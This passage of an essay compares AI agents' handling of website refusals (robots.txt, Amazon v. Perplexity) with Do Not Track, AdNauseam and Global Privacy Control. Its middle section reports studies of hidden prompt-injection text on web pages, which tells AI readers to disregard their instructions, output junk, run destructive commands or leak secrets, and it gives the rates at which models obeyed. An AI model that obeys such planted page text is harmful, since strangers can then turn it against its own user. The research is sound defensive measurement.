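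| Perplexity-User | Perplexity | fetches pages for users | generally ignores it |
| Google-Agent | Google | carries out tasks for users | generally ignores it |
| Claude-User | Anthropic | fetches pages for users | obeys it |

Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* points out that site owners need a login or a server-level block to keep Google-Agent out. The article also says that ChatGPT-User respects robots.txt, although OpenAI had already stopped promising this. If a trade publication missed the change, many site owners probably did too.

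Most site owners haven't refused even Claude-User, the fetcher whose operator promises to obey refusals. In TollBit's figures for North America, 26% of sites disallow it, according to Search Engine Journal, and the same share disallow Perplexity-User.

### Is an agent like a browser?

In *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, Kozak (2024) traces the disagreement to the word "crawler" in the formal robots.txt standard. If a program that fetches one page for one person isn't a crawler, robots.txt doesn't apply to it. Kozak suggests clarifying the standard or writing separate rules for these visits.

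The companies' main argument is that these programs work like browsers. When somebody types an address into Chrome, the browser fetches the page even if robots.txt disallows it. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) argues that AI assistants have blurred the line between a bot and a tool that serves a person's immediate needs. In Fast Company Middle East's summary, Perplexity holds that an agent should be able to reach anything its user could.

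This argument is most convincing for simple requests. Google's list of user-triggered fetchers also includes a tool that reads web pages aloud, and few site owners would want robots.txt to stop someone from listening to an article.

The comparison is weaker when the agent chooses the pages. Someone who asks an agent which tent to buy may never learn which shops it visited. The shops pay to serve the pages, but no person sees their adverts or their other products. Cloudflare argues that site owners should be able to allow some bot activities and refuse others, and that bots should respect signals such as robots.txt.

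Owners can also have selfish reasons to refuse. Amazon, which tried to keep Perplexity's agent out of its shop, launched its own AI agents in 2025. If AI companies had to honour every refusal, large sites could use refusals to shut out competitors.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's shop, and it repeated the refusal after the launch. These facts come from *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), an opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

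Comet didn't signal to Amazon when its agent was active. Browsers identify themselves with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Amazon wanted Comet's string to identify the agent so that Amazon could block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the agent out while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing* (2026), the court found that an agent with a user's permission to enter their account may still break the law if it keeps doing so after the website has prohibited it.

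The appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026, largely because of how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, and it alone contacts Amazon's servers. The agent takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the shop. Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the agent, which, unlike an ordinary browser, acts autonomously. Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout.

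The court decided that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

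Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the ruling stands while the case goes back to the district court.

Rijo (2026) writes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. This goes further than the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which considered two laws at an early stage of one case. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

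The reasoning may not protect agents that run on an AI company's own servers, such as Google-Agent, because those servers do contact the website. In an earlier case, the same court held Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The court distinguished Amazon's case partly because in the earlier one it had simply assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. A site that refuses a cloud-based agent might therefore have a stronger claim than Amazon had.

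When Perplexity ignored Amazon's refusal, Amazon built tools to block the agent and then went to court. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Amazon tried to sabotage the agent. The owner of a small website can't afford a lawsuit like this and may not be able to detect an agent that looks like an ordinary browser, but can add a hidden instruction in a minute.

### How common hidden instructions are

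Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection and added matching pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

The team searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as those telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Many of the 31,206 matches came from tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches, inspected examples by hand and reviewed unresolved matches individually. They confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

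Such pages are rare. In the Common Crawl part of the search, about one address in 124,000 contained a confirmed instruction. The true rate is probably higher, since the search could miss instructions that were disguised or not in English.

To work out what the instructions were for, the team used software to group those with similar meanings, and two researchers independently labelled each group. A group could have several labels, so the counts overlap (a host is roughly a website):

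| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Change the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all of the disruptive instructions are requests for junk, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Another 157 contain computer commands, some of which would delete files or database tables if an agent ran them.

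Instructions for identifying bots are usually meant to make an AI system reveal itself, for example by including a particular word in its reply. Site owners put them in forums, sign-up pages and job application forms to check whether a person is writing.

About 87% of the instructions are invisible to human visitors. More than half are in HTTP headers, which contain information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Others use text in the same colour as the background or letters too small to see.

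### Refusals written as instructions

Many of the data-protection instructions are refusals that forbid AI systems to train on a page or to reuse somebody's profile or biography. About half concern personal information and half copyright. Asking an AI system not to use a page isn't sabotage, so the 4,093 figure is not a count of attacks.

But refusal and disruption often occur on the same site. Of the 2,042 hosts the team found, 1,864 had disruptive instructions and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 must have had both (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042).

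Much of this overlap probably comes from one text, which tells AI systems to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely. Judging by the counts, the researchers seem to have labelled it as both disruption and protection of personal information. The text appears on 1,018 hosts, almost always on a single page of each. Since so many hosts carry the same text, they may well belong to one owner or run the same software.

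A refusal addressed to a language model is much less useful than one in robots.txt. A crawler can read robots.txt before it requests anything else, whereas an AI system reads the hidden instruction only after something has fetched the page. The wording also varies, so a company can't easily program its crawler to recognise every version. A ban on training may not reach the people who could act on it. A chatbot that summarises the page can't enforce the ban, because the company's staff decide what goes into the training data.

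AI companies also have good reason to make their models ignore such text. If a model follows instructions it finds on web pages, strangers can turn it against its user. As protection against this improves, sincere refusals written as instructions will have less effect. A standard signal avoids the conflict because ordinary software can read and obey it without the model having to follow instructions from the page.

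Khodayari and colleagues likewise call for machine-readable, enforceable and non-adversarial ways to express access preferences. They doubt that robots.txt is sufficient for agents.

### How often the instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether AI models follow these instructions. They randomly selected 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the full server response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser would show it. This made 5,200 runs.

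In 81 runs, or about 1.6%, the model followed the hidden instruction instead of just summarising the page. Small models were the most vulnerable:

| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Small models reading plain text followed the hidden instruction most often, in 8% of runs. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows which parts are hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. Models given HTML code or snapshots followed it in 1.1% of runs.

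A low rate can reflect failed runs as well as resistance. When the team supplied full server responses, models followed only 0.2% of the instructions, but 25.8% of the runs ended in errors because the input was too long for some models. In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway.

The test involved only summaries. An agent that can send email or spend money could do far more damage by obeying a single hidden instruction, and a longer task may give it more opportunities to go wrong. The 100 instructions also mixed refusals with pranks and sabotage, so the published rates don't show whether models follow a polite refusal more often than a demand for gibberish.

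Owners who use these instructions to keep AI systems away would be better served by an honoured refusal signal, and might gladly switch to one. But because the instructions have a low success rate, persuading these owners to remove them would prevent little direct harm at present.

### Google's scan of the web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published on 23 April, describes another search of Common Crawl. Google looked for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of the text and whether it seemed out of place on the page, and then checked the results by hand.

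One of Google's categories is deterring AI agents. Many sites tell AI systems not to crawl them. Google also found an instruction that sends AI readers to a separate page that loads text endlessly. An agent that obeyed a robots.txt rule covering the original page would avoid this tarpit.

Google's count of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google applies the label "malicious" to attempts to steal data or destroy files and counts deterrence separately, so the rise is weak evidence of a backlash against OpenAI's change to its ChatGPT-User policy during that period.

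Google doesn't give the number of cases behind the 32%, so the rise could be small in absolute terms. It also found little sophistication. Many of the people who planted destructive commands seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks on their own websites.

### Are the site owners aggrieved?

Khodayari and colleagues think hidden instructions appear mainly where content owners are in direct conflict with automated data collection. The many refusals they found support this. However, they inferred each aim from the text and didn't ask the owners. A page that tells AI systems to produce random numbers could belong to an angry publisher or to somebody who finds it funny. Some owners put their instructions in a header called "X-AI-Overlords", which sounds more like a joke than a complaint.

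The team sorted the instructions into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of all cases. Many owners may have copied a popular text without ever having had trouble with a crawler. The importance of refusals depends heavily on whether one counts instructions or hosts, partly because some hosts have very many instructions (one had 2,180). Data protection accounts for 27% of the instructions but appears on 88% of the hosts. Excluding the 1,018 hosts that share the text about repeating a phrase, at least 76% of hosts still have a data-protection instruction.

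All the hidden instructions from the October 2025 crawl came before OpenAI dropped its promise for ChatGPT-User and before Google added Google-Agent, so the page owners weren't reacting to those changes. The team also found that, among the Common Crawl pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained a hidden instruction. Most of the instructions seem to be older than Comet, which Perplexity released in 2025. The owners may have resented training crawlers or earlier fetchers. Repeating the search on a newer crawl could show whether the later policy changes led to more hidden instructions.

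Common Crawl also skips websites with login walls and anti-crawl directives, as Google notes, so the sites whose owners refuse most clearly are missing from Google's scan and from the Common Crawl pages that make up most of Khodayari and colleagues' sample. Both searches underestimate the problem if owners who refuse crawlers are also the most likely to sabotage them. But if owners who can refuse see less need for sabotage, the missing sites would contain fewer hidden instructions, which would support honouring refusals. Censys and Shodan may include some of these sites, but Khodayari and colleagues retrieved only pages that matched their search phrases, so they can't compare sites that refuse with sites that don't.

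Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so the owners of these pages in its archive had probably not disallowed it. Most of them could have, since site operators placed about 80% of the hidden instructions and, unlike most artists, can usually edit robots.txt. Some operators apparently forbade AI training in a hidden instruction but made no robots.txt refusal for Common Crawl to honour, which left the page open to an archive that many AI developers train on. They may have disallowed GPTBot and overlooked CCBot, or they may not have known about robots.txt.

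A site's popularity is weak evidence of why it uses hidden instructions. Hidden instructions are less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most common on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Smaller sites may use them because they lack better defences, but their owners may also be freer to play jokes.

If AI companies began to honour refusals of visits by fetchers and agents, owners who now forbid the reuse of a biography or an article would have a better way to refuse. The shared training opt-out of October 2026 doesn't help them with this, because it doesn't govern visits. Forums and employers could refuse agents instead of trying to trick them into revealing themselves, although a jobseeker running her own agent could still ignore the refusal. Thieves and people who want a chatbot to praise their product wouldn't refuse visits, because they need AI systems to read their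 pages. An agent that honoured refusals would therefore still encounter criminal and promotional instructions, which are more likely to harm its user than a request to leave a page alone.

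## Do Not Track, AdNauseam and Global Privacy Control

Web users could send a machine-readable refusal years before AI crawlers became a problem for website owners. Do Not Track is a line that a browser adds to its requests, asking websites not to track the user. The refusal goes from visitor to website, the opposite direction to robots.txt, but both signals depend on companies choosing to obey. Most companies ignored Do Not Track. Some people blocked trackers instead, and the browser extension AdNauseam fed trackers false data.

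### What "track" meant

An advertising company can track people across the web because many sites load its adverts. The first time someone's browser loads one, the company can have it store a cookie, a small file containing a unique number. The browser sends that number back whenever another site loads the company's adverts, so the company can link the person's visits.

In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission received a request for a Do Not Track list, modelled on the Do Not Call list for telephone sales. Browsers would have used it to avoid contacting trackers at all. Nothing came of it, as Hoyt recounts in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (2020). Two years later, the security researchers Christopher Soghoian, Sid Stamm and Dan Kaminsky built a prototype that asked companies to stop instead of blocking them. It sent two requests, one against targeted adverts and one against tracking,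 because many advertising companies let people refuse the adverts but went on collecting their data. The final version has only one:

```
DNT: 1
```

Soghoian wrote in 2011 that Stamm had built the first Do Not Track prototype in a few minutes, and that no advertising network had agreed to look for the signal. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari added it in the first four months of that year, and Chrome followed in November 2012.

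The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group in September 2011 to decide what a company should do when it received the signal. Its members included advertising companies, publishers, browser makers and privacy advocates such as EFF, and they disagreed about what counted as tracking. EFF's definition covered keeping any information that could connect records of what a person did or read, with some exceptions, such as for companies that measure a site's traffic. AdExchanger's *Do-Not-Track On by Default?* reports a privacy group's complaint that some in the advertising industry wanted marketing to remain permitted even after someone had switched the signal on. In April 2013, a draft by the W3C (2013) still called its definition of tracking provisional because the group had no consensus.

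*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) gives the final definition of tracking: collecting data about someone's activity across "multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. A context is whatever one company controls, or several control jointly. A newspaper could therefore record everything a reader did on its own site, but an advertising network could not combine that record with her visits to a pharmacy.

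Even then, a network that complied could have kept some data. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) lists four uses that Do Not Track would not have prevented: limiting how often a person sees an advert, billing and auditing, security, and fixing errors. EFF says in *Do Not Track*, its history of the signal, that it opposed these rules because companies could use the loopholes to continue wholesale tracking while claiming to comply.

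This was a failure of the first premise, that a signal can express what a person wants to refuse. A user might switch on Do Not Track to stop anyone keeping a record of her reading, but an advertising network might think she was refusing only targeted adverts. The network could then believe it had obeyed her when she thought it had ignored her. Site owners and AI companies similarly disagree about whether robots.txt covers user-triggered fetchers. The shared training opt-out of October 2026 leaves less room for such disagreement because it refuses one named use.

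### Microsoft's default setting

In May 2012 Microsoft decided to switch Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs the American advertising industry's self-regulation, replied that its members didn't have to honour a signal that a browser maker had set. "Machine-driven do not track does not represent user choice", it said in a statement AdExchanger published. Fielding, who worked at Adobe and co-edited the Do Not Track standard, changed the code of Apache, a widely used web server, so that it would delete the signal from any request sent by Internet Explorer 10.

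The industry gained from this argument, but the argument also had some merit. Do Not Track couldn't block tracking itself, so it could work only if companies accepted it as a real person's wish. Fielding and Singer write that a default setting would have made the signal meaningless. Under their standard, a browser sends nothing until its user makes a deliberate choice, which can include installing a browser made specifically for privacy. A draft described in AdExchanger's *The Explainer This Week's Do Not Track Meeting* would also have let websites reject signals from browsers that didn't offer a choice.

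People who leave a setting alone haven't chosen to be tracked either, which weakens the argument. Unless the law requires otherwise, the standard lets a company interpret a missing signal however it likes. Since most people never change their settings, whoever picks the default largely decides how many refusals a company receives.

Honouring a refusal signal costs more when more people send it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Tracking Do Not Track* reports that Chitika, an advertising network that honoured Do Not Track, received the signal from a little over 8% of users in a sample of its data. A network can probably do without targeted adverts for 8% of its audience, but losing them for everyone who used Internet Explorer 10 would have been much more expensive. AI companies may likewise find opt-outs easy to accept as long as few people use them.

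The default also harmed people who wanted to refuse tracking. A company that rejected every signal from Internet Explorer 10 rejected theirs too, because it could not tell them apart from users who had never seen the setting. Microsoft dropped the default in April 2015. Because of the dispute, companies could by then deny that the signal expressed anyone's wishes, and they used this as a reason not to obey it.

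The same objection could arise in AI training, for example when Carbonmade refuses GPTBot for all the artists it hosts. Carbonmade's position is stronger than Microsoft's, though, because it runs the servers and can refuse on its own behalf.

### The end of Do Not Track

Do Not Track failed on the second premise, obedience. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the working group in September 2013, according to the National Law Review. The group continued without it until January 2019, when it closed because, Fielding and Singer explain, too few companies had adopted the standard and there was little sign that more planned to.

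A few well-known websites had honoured the signal, including Reddit, Twitter, Medium and Pinterest. Twitter stopped in May 2017, saying that no industry-standard approach had emerged. Hoyt reports that Reddit had also stopped by 2020, giving a similar reason. Companies could thus justify ignoring users by citing the lack of an agreement, for which the industry was partly responsible.

California required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but they could comply by disclosing that they ignored it. The signal may have had more force in Germany. In a discussion of Privacy Badger's code opened by Lenni-builder (2024), a developer quotes a headline about a German court that barred LinkedIn from ignoring the signal.

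Users also had trouble seeing which sites obeyed, which bears on the third premise. The W3C's standard let a website state whether it was tracking a visitor, but few sites adopted it, and users had to trust the statements of those that did. An email exchange that includes Novak (2018) cites a count of 117,051 websites, nearly 12% of the million searched, whose code used the browser's Do Not Track setting in some way. Code can read the setting for many reasons, so the figure doesn't show how many sites stopped tracking anyone.

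Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari in March 2019. So few people sent the signal that it helped trackers recognise them. Firefox removed its checkbox in version 135, although a poster in fria's forum thread *Remove References to DNT* (2025) says the browser still sends the signal for people who block tracking content. Chrome still offers the setting, but it is off by default. Google's *Turn "Do Not Track" on or off* says that most web services, including Google's own, don't change their behaviour when they receive the signal.

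The fourth premise, that people stop sabotaging companies that respect their refusals, was never properly tested because so few companies did respect them. AdNauseam is the closest thing to a test.

### AdNauseam's exemption

AdNauseam clicks on adverts so that advertising companies can't tell what its users are interested in. It uses public lists to find the adverts on a page, downloads them and, if the user wishes, hides them. It then sends the advertiser the request that a real click would have sent. The user can set the probability of a click from 0 to 100%. To protect the user from malicious adverts, the extension blocks the cookies and doesn't run any code sent back in response.

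The computer scientist and artist Daniel Howe and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum helped create AdNauseam. Their paper *Engineering Privacy and Protest* gives two reasons for clicking on adverts instead of just blocking them. First, a blocker protects only the people who install it, whereas false clicks could make the advertising companies' combined data less accurate and so less valuable. Second, clicking is a protest. Advertisers generally pay for clicks, so false ones might make them trust the advertising networks less.

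AdNauseam works much like data poisoning, though it isn't sabotage of an AI system. By default, it does not "hide, block, or click" a site's adverts if the site commits to EFF's Do Not Track policy.

EFF wrote the policy after the W3C talks stalled. A company commits to it by posting an exact copy at a fixed place on its site:

```
/.well-known/dnt-policy.txt
```

A browser extension can request this file and check that it contains the approved text, so it doesn't need to interpret each company's own privacy policy. A company that posts EFF's *DNT Policy* promises to discard unique identifiers for anyone who sends Do Not Track and to delete its remaining logs within ten days. It must also hold its partners to the same rules and reaffirm its compliance every year. The policy allows exceptions for purposes such as security and completing a purchase.

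EFF's policy avoids the dispute over Microsoft's default by covering only people who chose the setting or installed software designed mainly for privacy. It also settles what "track" means, but only for companies willing to accept EFF's definition. EFF says the policy isn't for advertising companies that need to put a unique cookie in everyone's browser.

The software can verify that a company made the promise, but not that the company keeps it. EFF says it can't enforce the policy or monitor compliance, although it believes posting the policy in bad faith would be a deceptive trade practice. AdNauseam would therefore spare a company that posted the file but secretly kept tracking, and would click on the adverts of one that obeyed Do Not Track but never posted the file. A maze behind a robots.txt rule has neither problem, because a crawler avoids the maze by obeying the rule.

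Howe and Nissenbaum wanted something that companies could grant. They write that their main target is tracking without consent, not advertising, and that adverts which don't track people could still pay for free websites. The founders of Poison Fountain, by contrast, make a demand that no AI company could meet. AdNauseam shows that saboteurs with a specific grievance may build into their tool a condition for ending the sabotage.

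The exemption is weaker evidence about the people who installed AdNauseam, because they can switch it off. Howe and Nissenbaum don't know how many users did, because they designed the extension never to send them data about its use.

### Did the exemption change any company's conduct?

EFF launched the policy in August 2015 with the privacy company Disconnect. Medium, DuckDuckGo, the analytics company Mixpanel and the ad blocker AdBlock joined them. Several of these partners already sold or promoted privacy, so they probably gave up little by posting the policy.

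Adzerk is a better test because it made its money from advertising, serving billions of adverts a month for customers including Reddit and Stack Overflow. In September 2015, according to EFF, it became the first advertising company to support the policy. Its chief executive, James Avery, said that users' discomfort about their data was leading to a boom in ad blocking and that adverts which respected their choices would "be visible in more users' browsers". An exemption lets a company show adverts again to people it stops tracking.

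*Do Not Track*, a documentation page from Kevel (formerly Adzerk), describes a setting that let customers honour the signal. With it on, the company stopped recording the IP addresses of people who sent Do Not Track, stopped adding to their stored profiles and set no advertising cookies in their browsers. It showed them only adverts marked as compliant. A stricter setting treated every visitor this way. But each customer had to ask for the feature, and Kevel now lists it as deprecated.

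AdNauseam probably had little influence on Adzerk, which joined within about a month of the policy's launch. AdNauseam's full release, with versions for Chrome and Opera, came about nine months later. Avery mentioned ad blocking but not false clicks. The episode is therefore some evidence that exemptions from blocking can change a company's conduct, but almost none that exemptions from sabotage can.

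Few other advertising companies followed. EFF's *How to Implement DNT* (2017) still recommended the policy as a way to avoid being blocked, and named AdNauseam, Disconnect and EFF's Privacy Badger among the tools that checked for it. In 2020, Hoyt wrote that the idea didn't seem to have taken off with advertisers.

One reason may be that AdNauseam posed little threat. Howe and Nissenbaum distributed just over 50,000 copies in the six months after the full release. They also had no evidence that advertising companies counted the decoy clicks or that the clicks changed anyone's profile. They write that a network could defeat the tool by replying to each click with code and counting the click only if the code runs. AdNauseam doesn't run the code, so its clicks wouldn't be counted.

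An ad network could also filter out data from users who click on everything. Those users would escape profiling, but the data on everyone else would be as accurate as before. A lower click rate is harder to detect but adds less noise.

### Google's ban

In January 2017 Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome store, where most users had got it. Google also stopped people from installing it by hand, so existing users lost access to the data they had saved in it.

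When Howe and Nissenbaum asked why, Google replied that an extension must have a single purpose that is clear to users. It added in a later email that one extension shouldn't both block and hide content. The developers found this hard to believe because most ad blockers do both and Google hadn't banned them. They suspect that Google objected because the tool opposed its core business. Theirs is the only account available, but if it is accurate, Google's stated reason looks weak. Google may also have worried about fraud, since AdNauseam sends advertisers clicks from people who never saw their adverts. Howe and Nissenbaum argue that this isn't click fraud because click fraud involves clicking for money.

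Google could have earned the exemption by posting EFF's policy and giving up tracking for everyone who sent the signal. Instead, it removed the extension from its store, which was far easier. Conditional sabotage pushes a company to comply only if the company has no easier way to escape the harm. AI companies can't remove tarpits such as Nepenthes or Iocaine, because they don't control the web servers that run them, but they can filter out the tarpits' pages or skip the sites.

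### Privacy Badger and paid exemptions

Privacy Badger, a browser extension from EFF, blocks trackers without sending them false data. It sends Do Not Track with every request and monitors how companies respond. If it detects the same company tracking the user on three sites, it stops loading anything from that company. It allows adverts that don't track anyone.

EFF's *Privacy Badger* describes two ways for a company to avoid being blocked. It can post the Do Not Track policy, as with AdNauseam, or stop tracking people who send the signal, so that the extension doesn't learn to block it. The second way doesn't depend on trusting a promise, because it rewards companies for what they do. It works because a browser extension can see many tracking methods, such as cookies with unique numbers.

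A company on Privacy Badger's block list that stops tracking may stay blocked for most users until the list is updated. If the company posts the policy, most copies of the extension will detect this the next time they encounter its site.

In late 2011 Eyeo, the owner of Adblock Plus, introduced a much more successful exemption, called Acceptable Ads, for adverts that met its rules on size, format and placement. The rules did not cover tracking. Amazon, Google and the advertising company Criteo paid to take part, and the list of exempt domains grew to more than 10,000, according to EFF. Companies above a certain size had to pay Eyeo 30% of the revenue from the unblocked adverts.

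Eyeo offered to let adverts through a very popular blocker and asked only for smaller adverts and a share of the revenue. EFF asked companies to stop tracking people, though tracking was the main business of many of them. Advertising companies apparently respond to offers of exemption when complying costs them less than being blocked. If the same is true of AI companies, conditional sabotage is more likely to win a modest concession, such as slower crawling, than to make them give up valuable data.

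The paid scheme also harmed some of the people it was supposed to serve. It was on by default and overrode privacy filters that users had installed, so EFF believes millions were tracked without knowing it. Adblock Plus later added a version that excludes third-party tracking. Adblock Plus' *Using Do Not Track* tells people to switch on Do Not Track to use this version, so the old signal still has a small use.

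### Did the failure of Do Not Track cause ad blocking?

The W3C's Do Not Track group stalled in 2012, the advertising industry left in 2013, and in 2015 Avery was describing a boom in ad blocking. People may have turned to blockers because companies had ignored their refusals, but the timing alone does not establish this. A similar explanation for sabotage of AI systems would strongly support honouring robots.txt.

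But ad blocking was already popular when Do Not Track was new. Eyeo started charging for exemptions in late 2011, within months of the first browsers adding the signal and around the time the W3C group first met. Advertisers wouldn't have paid to reach Adblock Plus users unless there were many of them.

People had other reasons to block adverts. In its history of Do Not Track, EFF attributes the rise of ad blocking to adverts becoming more numerous and intrusive. EFF had campaigned for the signal, so we might have expected it to blame the signal's failure instead, which makes this fairly good evidence that annoyance mattered a lot. Avery put more weight on privacy, and EFF wrote elsewhere that many people install blockers for privacy and security as well.

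Hoyt cites a DuckDuckGo finding that about 23% of American adults had Do Not Track switched on in November 2018, although most websites ignored it. Many users may not have known this, and those who thought the setting worked had no reason to feel betrayed.

The link is much clearer for the people who made the tools. EFF says it developed its policy and Privacy Badger because the W3C talks failed. EFF's *A Guide for Consumers Who Want to Protect Their Privacy* also recommends Privacy Badger because not all websites honour the signal. AdNauseam's website says the extension lets people take matters into their own hands, given "the industry's failure to self-regulate".

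A few well-informed people therefore responded to ignored refusals by building tools, which others could then install for their own reasons. Tarpits may have spread in the same way. If so, honouring refusals early might prevent someone from writing another tarpit like Nepenthes, but honouring them later wouldn't remove the tools that already exist.

Browser makers also moved from asking sites not to track users to blocking trackers, which doesn't require the trackers' cooperation. Apple restricted tracking cookies in Safari, Firefox added similar protection in September 2019, and Microsoft included tracking prevention in the new version of Edge in January 2020.

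### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) dates from 2020 and works almost exactly like Do Not Track. The browser adds a different line to its requests:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

The main difference is that GPC has legal force, as does a reservation of rights under European copyright law. Californians have the right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information, and the state's regulations treat GPC as a valid way to exercise it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) sets out what a business must do when it receives the signal. The business must stop selling and sharing data linked to that browser, including data in a profile that doesn't contain the user's name. If the user is logged in, the refusal also covers their account. The business must comply within 15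 working days, and if it sells the user's data in the meantime, it must tell the buyers that the user has opted out.

These rules address most of Do Not Track's problems. Users refuse sale and sharing, which the law defines, instead of undefined "tracking". Businesses also have to show visitors whether they have processed the signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Preference Signal Honored". This notice helps with the third premise, although it is still the company's own statement.

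California's rule on default signals is less strict than the W3C's. The signal counts if the browser or extension makes clear to users, in its settings or public description, that it will opt them out. Privacy Badger can therefore send GPC as soon as somebody installs it.

At least eleven other states, including Texas, Colorado and New Jersey, now require businesses to honour GPC or similar signals. Louisiana will follow in January 2027 and Vermont a year later.

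GPC also solves a timing problem that affects other opt-outs. The program that records a visitor's privacy choices often loads after the first trackers, which may already have her data by then. The browser sends GPC with its first request, so a website can leave the trackers out from the start. In *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, the slides for a session held by the California agency, Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) count 223 outside companies or services whose code reads the signal, including 101 that read no other privacy signal.

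### Enforcement and compliance

California has punished companies that ignored GPC. Zimmeck and colleagues list five examples, brought either by the state's Attorney General or by the Privacy Protection Agency:

| Company | Date | Brought by |
|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | Attorney General |
| Healthline Media | July 2025 | Attorney General |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | Agency |
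| Disney | February 2026 | Attorney General |
| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | Agency |

Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million and PlayOn $1.1 million. These are small sums for a large retailer, but no American regulator seems to have fined anyone for ignoring Do Not Track. In September 2025 the agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut also began jointly investigating businesses they suspected of ignoring GPC.

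Legal force hasn't produced full compliance. The slides by Zimmeck and colleagues cite a Consumer Reports study which, according to its title, found that many companies may be ignoring opt-out requests under state privacy laws. They also cite a 2025 study by Hausladen and colleagues that tracks websites' compliance over time. Rasaii and colleagues (2025) found that switching on GPC initially reduced what they call intractable cookies by 30% on average, and that rejecting the sites' cookie banners could remove a further 32% on later visits. The signal changed what some websites did, but we can't tell from a cookie count how many of them broke the law, because the law restricts selling and sharing data and still allows many cookies.

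Some companies may ignore a Californian's signal because they wrongly place her in a state with no law requiring them to honour it. In a letter to state attorneys general, US senator Ron Wyden complained that many companies were undermining people's rights by using flawed methods to work out their location.

Researchers can study how a website responds to GPC by visiting it with the signal on and off and comparing the cookies and the data their browser sends. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a finished AI model. A law that made AI training opt-outs binding would therefore probably be harder to enforce, unless companies had to keep records of their training data and show them to inspectors.

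The advertising industry still resists the signal. The Digital Advertising Alliance and three other trade groups opposed a bill, passed by California's legislature in 2025, that would require browsers to offer it. They argued that the state's privacy law doesn't require companies to honour settings such as GPC, according to MediaPost's *California Passes Bill Mandating Browser-Based Opt-Out Controls*. The Attorney General had treated honouring GPC as a requirement since the Sephora case in 2022.

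Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Opt Me Out Act in October 2025, after vetoing a similar bill the year before, as EPIC reported in *California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online* (2025). From 1 January 2027, every browser must let Californians send an opt-out signal. Firefox already does, and Chrome's developers were planning to add GPC when Windows Report published *Google Chrome catches up on Global Privacy Control*. Until the requirement takes effect, people whose browser lacks the setting have to find and install an extension, as CalPrivacy's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026) explains, or opt out on each website separately.

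### Did blocking fall where the signal became binding?

If honoured refusals reduce people's motive to fight back, Californians should now have less reason to block trackers or send them false clicks. The settlements and cookie counts don't show whether they do either less often. Blocker use could also rise or fall for unrelated reasons, such as more annoying adverts or a change in what Chrome lets extensions do.

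The toolmakers, at least, have kept their countermeasures. Privacy Badger now sends GPC alongside Do Not Track and still blocks trackers. EFF, its developer, says it uses both approaches because the privacy laws "are not perfect". AdNauseam's website still presents the extension as a remedy for the ad industry's failure to regulate itself.

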